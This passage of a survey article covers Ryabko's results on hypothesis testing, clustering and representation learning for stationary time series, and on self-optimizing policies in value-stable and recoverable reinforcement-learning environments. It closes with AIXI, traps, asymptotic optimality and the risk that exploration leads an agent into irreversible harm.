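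Khaleghi and Ryabko (2019), in *Clustering piecewise stationary processes*, combined the two problems by clustering recordings that may each contain changes. Two recordings belong in the same cluster if the same set of stationary processes generated them. The algorithms are consistent without further assumptions about those processes.

### Which hypotheses can be tested

Ryabko also looked for a general rule that separates testable hypotheses from untestable ones. In *A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes* (2009), he considered tests of a hypothesis H_0, a set of stationary ergodic processes, against all other stationary ergodic processes. He required the tests to have asymmetric consistency, which consists of two conditions. For any chosen level α, the test may wrongly reject H_0 with probability at most α at every sample size. If H_0 is false, the test must reject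 it from some point on with probability 1.

In words, such a test exists if every process that members of H_0 can approximate is made up entirely of ergodic processes in H_0. For the exact statement, let the closure of H_0 consist of its members and all their limits in distributional distance. For a stationary process ρ, let W_ρ(H_0) be the probability that an ergodic process picked at random from the mixture ρ belongs to H_0. For processes with finitely many symbols, a consistent test exists if and only if

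W_ρ(H_0) = 1 for every ρ in the closure of H_0.

The condition is necessary because, at any fixed sample size, a small change in the process only slightly changes the probability of rejection, so the bound α holds for the whole closure of H_0. Suppose some ρ in the closure is a mixture that gives weight w to processes outside H_0. The test must eventually reject when the data come from one of those processes, so its probability of rejection under ρ rises to at least w as the sample grows. This contradicts the bound if α is below w.

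The sequence that rarely switches shows how the condition can fail. Let H_0 be the hypothesis that two samples come from the same Markov chain, and take two independent copies of that sequence. As the switching probability goes to zero, the limit is a pair of constant sequences, and each of the four combinations of 0s and 1s has probability 1/4. So a test with α below 1/4 can't reject H_0 when one sample is all 0s and the other all 1s, however long they are. It therefore can't distinguish a source that always produces 0 from one that always produces 1.

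Other hypotheses meet the criterion and can be tested, including that the data follow one fully specified process, that a Markov process has memory of at most k steps, and that a hidden Markov process has at most k states. But no test exists for the hypothesis that the memory has some finite length, because finite-memory processes can approximate every stationary process. The test described in the proof of the criterion works whenever any test does, but it is not a practical algorithm, since its input can be any set of processes.

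*Uniform hypothesis testing for finite-valued stationary processes* (2011) studies a stricter standard, under which a single sample size must control both types of error for all processes at once. No hypothesis can be tested against its complement in this sense unless one of the two is empty. Leaving a small gap between the hypotheses solves the problem for i.i.d. data, but a gap in distributional distance may not be enough for stationary data. A process can be close to one alternative overall and still have rare but very long periods in which it behaves like the process in H_0, and a sample may fall entirely within such a period. Ryabko concludes that hypotheses of this kind need to be stated using a stronger distance.

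A different obstacle prevents testing whether two series are independent. Suppose two points start at independent random positions on a circle and move by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step, while we record only which half each is in. The two series are independent. But the gap between the points never changes, so the pair is a mixture of ergodic processes, each with a fixed gap and two dependent series. Adding a little random noise to the steps gives ergodic pairs that are independent and converge to this mixture as the noise shrinks, so the criterion rules out a test.

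The table compares the two hypotheses. Asymptotic consistency is a weaker standard that requires only that the number of errors be finite and sets no limit on errors at a given sample size. For independence, the result in the Markov column assumes a known bound on the memory.

| Hypothesis | Standard | I.i.d. | Markov | Stationary ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | Asymmetric | Test exists | No test | No test |
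| Same source | Asymptotic | Test exists | Test exists | No test |
| Independence | Asymmetric | Test exists | Test exists | No test |
| Independence | Asymptotic | Test exists | Test exists | Open in 2019 |

### Other distances and other kinds of data

Counting words is a crude way to compare complex data. In *Reducing statistical time-series problems to binary classification* (2012), Ryabko and Mary replaced it with classifiers built for i.i.d. data. For each length k, they use the classifier that best separates stretches of k observations in one sample from those in the other, as measured by the difference between the shares of stretches it labels 1 in the two samples. This difference replaces the inner sum in the distributional distance, and the result is called the "telescope distance". Its estimate is consistent if the set of classifiers for each k has finite VC dimension and meets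 a mild technical condition. The clustering and three-sample algorithms can then use this distance without other changes.

Grouping series into clusters that are independent of one another requires more than comparing pairs. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed and a third bit is 1 if exactly one of them lands heads (the XOR of the two results). Any two of the three bits are independent, but together they determine the third. In *Independence clustering (without a matrix)*, Ryabko (2017) uses the mutual information between whole groups, which is 1 bit between any one of these bits and the other two. If the joint distribution is known, his algorithm finds the finest grouping of N variables into k independent clusters with at most 2kN² comparisons, without knowing k in advance. A version for i.i.d. samples also works with k unknown. For stationary data, he gives a consistent algorithm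 only for known k, and the computation it needs grows quickly with k. He left experiments to future work.

Large networks such as the web can also be treated as random data. Ryabko (2017), in *Hypotheses testing on infinite random graphs*, samples an infinite graph by following a random walk and recording the surroundings of each node it visits. The graph is stationary if its distribution looks the same from the next node on the walk as from the first. If the number of links per node has a known limit, the criterion for tests carries over. For example, a test can reject the hypothesis that a graph has no cycles of a given length as soon as the walk finds one. But there is no general test of whether a given pattern has a probability below some positive threshold, since a mixture can meet the threshold on average while some of its components exceed it.

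The last extension concerns how to simplify complex observations, such as camera images, without losing the patterns that connect them over time. Ryabko (2013), in *Unsupervised model-free representation learning*, looks for a function f that maps each observation X to one of finitely many labels and maximises the time-series information

h_0(f(X)) − h_∞(f(X)).

Here h_0 is the entropy of a single label, and h_∞ is the entropy of the next label given the whole past. A label that is an independent fair coin toss at every step scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A label that alternates between 0 and 1 scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit, because its past determines its next value. The method needs no rewards or other feedback, and Ryabko also applied it to control problems.

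## When an agent can learn to act well in an unknown environment

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas in prediction the data do not depend on the forecasts. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The probabilities of the observation and reward may depend in any way on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment is the rule that determines these probabilities, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

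Hutter's AIXI applies Solomonoff's kind of mixture to this problem. It gives a starting weight to every computable environment, updates the weights as observations and rewards come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward under the mixture. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which cites the 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the starting weights, though another agent may do better in any particular environment. In prediction, a mixture also guarantees a small loss on each source it contains, but according to Hutter's overview, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, no similar bound can hold for agents that act.

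### Environments that allow recovery

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, looked for classes of environments for which a single policy does as well as possible in every environment in the class. A conference version, *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, appeared in 2006. For an environment ν, let V*_ν be the highest long-run average reward that any policy can reach, even one designed with knowledge of ν. A policy is self-optimizing for a class if its average reward converges to V*_ν with probability 1 in every environment ν in the class.

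An agent that does not know its environment will make mistakes at first, so it can reach V*_ν only if those mistakes do no permanent harm. Ryabko and Hutter define two versions of this condition. An environment is recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy still attains the best upper limit of average reward. The upper limit is the highest level that the average keeps coming close to. If an agent's average reward swings between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, its upper limit is 0.8, even if the average is near 0.2 most of the time.

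Value-stability also limits how much reward an agent loses while recovering from mistakes. Suppose agent A takes k possibly bad actions, then learns what the environment is and acts optimally from there, while agent B acts optimally from the beginning. The environment is value-stable if the reward A loses relative to B after step k grows more slowly than k. For example, if this loss is √k, A loses about 100 units of reward after ten thousand wrong steps and about 1,000 after a million.

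For the exact definition, let R_B be B's expected reward over the n steps after step k, and R_A the reward that A actually receives. For every ε > 0 and every history of A's first k steps, the definition requires

P(R_B − R_A > d(k,ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n,ε),

where d(k,ε)/k tends to zero as k grows and the sum of φ(n,ε) over all n is finite. The term d(k,ε) is the cost of recovery, and nε allows for chance.

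The main theorem is that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. If the environments are only recoverable, some policy attains the best upper limit of average reward in each of them, but its average may repeatedly fall below that level.

### How the policy works

The proof constructs the policy, starting with the case where the environments are deterministic and arranged in a list. The agent takes the first environment in the list that agrees with the data as its working hypothesis and acts optimally for it until the average reward is close to the predicted value. It then picks an environment whose best average reward is higher and acts for a while as if it were the true one.

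If the higher reward does not appear, the agent discards the alternative and later tests the next one. If it does appear, the agent alternates between the two hypotheses and requires the reward to match each predicted value more and more closely. The data must eventually rule out one of the two, because no policy could keep reaching the higher average if the working hypothesis were true.

For instance, suppose button a always gives a reward of 1 and button b gives 0 under the working hypothesis. Under the alternative, b gives 2 after ten presses in a row. The agent presses a 1,000 times and then b 11 times. If the last press gives no reward, the alternative is wrong, and the agent has given up 11 units of reward to test it.

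After finitely many changes, the agent's working hypothesis settles permanently on the true environment or one that fits the data equally well. The agent keeps testing alternatives, but the share of its time spent on tests tends to zero. The proof needs value-stability to keep the tests short enough for this. Even if an alternative is true, its higher reward may take about d(k,ε) steps to appear after k steps of other behaviour, so a fair test has to last longer than that. If d(k,ε) is small compared with k, the test can be too.

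When rewards are random, the data rarely rule out an environment with certainty. The agent therefore divides the probability of the history under each environment by its probability under a mixture of the whole class. For the true environment, this ratio stays above some positive number with probability 1. For an environment that is incompatible with the true one in the long run, it tends to zero. The agent sets aside environments whose ratio is below a threshold. Each time it has to abandon the environment it had assumed to be true, it halves the threshold, so that it can reconsider an environment whose ratio fell below it by chance.

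The policy for recoverable environments is simpler. It gives each environment on the list infinitely many turns. During each turn, it acts optimally for that environment until the average reward comes close to the environment's best value or the ratio becomes too small. The average reward approaches its best level whenever the true environment has its turn, but it may drop during the long trials of other environments.

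### Which environments qualify

Many standard models are value-stable. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the action and the current state, which the agent can see. A finite MDP is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often. Finite ergodic MDPs are value-stable because an agent that has made k mistakes can return to a good state in an expected time that does not depend on k. Sequence prediction is also value-stable, because an agent that learns the true probabilities can forecast correctly from the next step on.

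Ryabko and Hutter also give an example that no finite Markov model describes. An agent faces an endless row of slot machines, or "arms", numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each machine gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise gives 0. The agent starts at machine 0 and can play the current machine, move up by one or move down. Moving gives no reward.

If moving down always leads back to machine 0, the environment is value-stable. An agent that knows the probabilities can reach the best possible average while climbing so slowly that it is never above machine √t at step t. After k wasted steps, an agent can therefore catch up by returning to machine 0 and climbing about √k machines.

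If moving down takes the agent back by only one machine, value-stability can fail. For example, if machine 0 always gives a reward and the others never do, then after n moves up the agent needs n moves down before it can get any reward. Recovery time is therefore proportional to the number of mistakes. The environment is still recoverable, since the agent can always go back.

A class of environments with rewards 0, 1 and 2 shows that when the reward lost in recovery is proportional to k, there may be no policy that does well in every environment of the class. In the base environment, button a always gives a reward of 1 and button b always gives 0. The class also contains a variant for each positive integer s. In variant s, a still gives 1, but b gives 2 if the agent has pressed a at least s times and its longest run of b's exceeds the total number of a's.

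After 1,000 presses of a, an agent needs to press b 1,001 times in a row to test for such a variant. In the base environment these presses of b earn no reward, and the agent's average reward falls to about one half. If the agent ever stops testing, it fails in every variant with a large enough s. If it keeps testing forever, its average reward in the base environment repeatedly falls to one half or less, although always pressing a would give an average of 1.

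Without the base environment, the variants have a self-optimizing policy even though they are not value-stable. The agent tests b for longer and longer periods until it gives a reward of 2, then presses b forever. One of the tests is certain to succeed, so the losses before it do not affect the long-run average reward. Value-stability is therefore sufficient for learning but not necessary.

The theorem can also fail for uncountable classes. For example, each binary sequence defines an environment that gives a reward of 1 when the agent correctly guesses the next symbol and 0 otherwise. All these environments are value-stable, but no policy does well in all of them, just as no predictor succeeds on every sequence. The countability condition also excludes continuous families such as the set of all ergodic MDPs, although other methods can handle finite ergodic MDPs. Ryabko and Hutter thought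 that perhaps the main open problem was to find out when the condition can be dropped.

### When actions are irreversible

The paper gives a weaker guarantee for environments with traps, meaning actions or states after which the best long-run reward is out of reach. The worst-case value W*_ν is the greatest lower bound, over all possible finite histories, of the best average reward an agent can still attain. For any countable class that satisfies a matching version of value-stability, one policy earns a long-run average reward of at least W*_ν in every environment ν in the class.

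If one wrong action can reduce the best attainable reward from 1 to 0.1 per step, the theorem guarantees only 0.1. If the action can reduce it to 0, the theorem guarantees nothing. The policy recalculates the best attainable reward after every step, so it distinguishes permanent damage from a temporary loss, but it cannot identify in advance which untried action will cause permanent damage.

### Choosing a state representation

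Nguyen, Maillard and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning* that the 2008 theorem does not show how quickly an agent learns. Ryabko and several co-authors obtained rates of learning for a narrower problem. In this problem, the agent has a set of candidate representations, each mapping histories to a finite set of states, for example by keeping only the last one or two observations. At least one candidate turns the problem into an MDP, but the agent does not know which.

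*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Munos and Ryabko, 2013, first presented in 2011) introduced the algorithm BLB. It tries each of the candidate state representations for the same length of time, then uses the one with the highest lower bound on reward for as long as the rewards stay high enough. It never has to test whether a candidate is Markov, because one that isn't does no harm if it yields high rewards. After T steps its regret is of order T^(2/3), plus a constant that can be exponential in the time needed to travel between states. Nguyen and colleagues removed that constant and allowed countably many candidates.

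Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues announced an improvement to order √T in *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Over a million steps, this would reduce the regret from about 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko extended the method to candidates that are only approximately Markov in *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), but the regret per step then does not vanish.

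However, the √T proof relied on an earlier result that turned out to contain an error, which also affects the 2014 bounds. *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues but not Ryabko, proved the √T rate with a new, simpler algorithm.

### What this means for AIXI

AIXI's class of environments is countable, but it contains traps. In one environment, for example, taking action a first leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and taking b first leads to 0 forever. In another, the effects are reversed. Both environments are computable, and whichever action the agent takes first, it gets 0 forever in one of them. No policy is therefore self-optimizing for AIXI's whole class, and Ryabko and Hutter's theorem does not cover that class.

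The theorem does apply to agents with a smaller class of environments. Hutter had shown in 2002 that an agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of a class is self-optimizing for that class if any policy is. An agent like AIXI whose mixture contains only value-stable environments can therefore learn to act optimally in each of them.

The restriction to such environments is crucial for safety. The policy in the proof tries out every hypothesis under which the agent could earn more reward, and this is harmless only because the agent can always recover. Where mistakes are permanent, the main guarantee no longer holds, and nothing in the policy makes the agent avoid dangerous experiments. In his 2020 book, Ryabko describes traps as potentially fatal actions after which meaningful inference is no longer possible. He cites the 2008 paper for "some possible solutions".

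### Later work on optimal agents

Hutter's survey *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists both versions of the paper in its references. Later research on AIXI's full class, by Hutter and others but not Ryabko, mostly used a different standard, asymptotic optimality, which an agent meets if its expected future reward approaches the best still possible from its current situation. An agent caught in an inescapable trap counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from there. It would not count as self-optimizing, because that standard compares its average reward with V*_ν, the best average available from the start.

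Even this standard is hard to meet. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies deterministic computable environments and agents that give later rewards less weight. It proves that, for any computable way of weighting the rewards, no deterministic policy can be asymptotically optimal at every step in the limit. If the weights shrink geometrically, some uncomputable policy is optimal on average over time. But if the weight of step k is 1/(k(k + 1)), even optimality on average is impossible. The agent's planning horizon then grows in proportion to its age, so a fair test of an alternative takes up a fixed share of its life, as in the two-button example.

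AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter credit Orseau with the proof. The starting weights can make the problem much worse. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some weights make AIXI follow a given policy forever, even a suboptimal one, as long as that policy earns enough reward. They can do this by favouring environments where any departure from the policy leads into a trap. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Leike and Hutter, concludes that AIXI has no remaining nontrivial optimality result that holds for every choice of weights.

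One remedy is Thompson sampling, which Leike and co-authors analysed in 2016. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), returns to recoverability, defined somewhat differently. An agent cannot achieve regret that grows more slowly than time in general environments, but in recoverable ones it can still do so after any finite history.

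In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed that their agent, Inq, meets the stricter standard in all computable environments, including random ones, if its planning horizon is bounded. Inq explores at random and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. They warn that meeting the standard does not ensure good results, because an agent that destroys itself at the first step also meets it.

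A year later, Cohen and co-authors argued in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that in a dangerous world, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every environment must explore so much that it ends up destroyed or incapacitated. AIXI may avoid this because it can decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, but for the same reason it may never discover the best policy.

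Other work changes the class of environments or the design of the agent. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) covers compact classes, which can be uncountable, so it makes some progress on the question that Ryabko and Hutter left open. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts the returns from its actions rather than the environment's behaviour. AIQI is asymptotically optimal up to a chosen error if its class of predictors satisfies a "grain of truth" condition, which roughly means that the truth has positive weight. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than reward and notes that objective guarantees are still hard to prove in such general settings.

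### Ryabko's view of prediction and intelligence

In the 2009 paper *Characterizing predictable classes of processes*, Ryabko called prediction "a basic ingredient for constructing intelligent systems". He argued that to find the best behaviour in an unknown environment, an agent must at least be able to predict how the relevant parts of that environment will respond.

In the 2020 book, Ryabko stressed that prediction is not enough. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it must also decide what to observe. This is the problem of exploration, and he saw no reason to expect the theorems on mixtures to carry over to it. He proposed breaking learning problems into building blocks and solving each one separately. Hypothesis testing seemed to him to be another block, independent of prediction. He conjectured, "on a very high level", that all other inference problems, including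 learning to act, might reduce to prediction, exploration and testing. The policy from 2008 already combines the three. The agent uses each hypothesis to predict rewards, explores the more rewarding hypotheses, and uses a test to remove those that do not fit the data.
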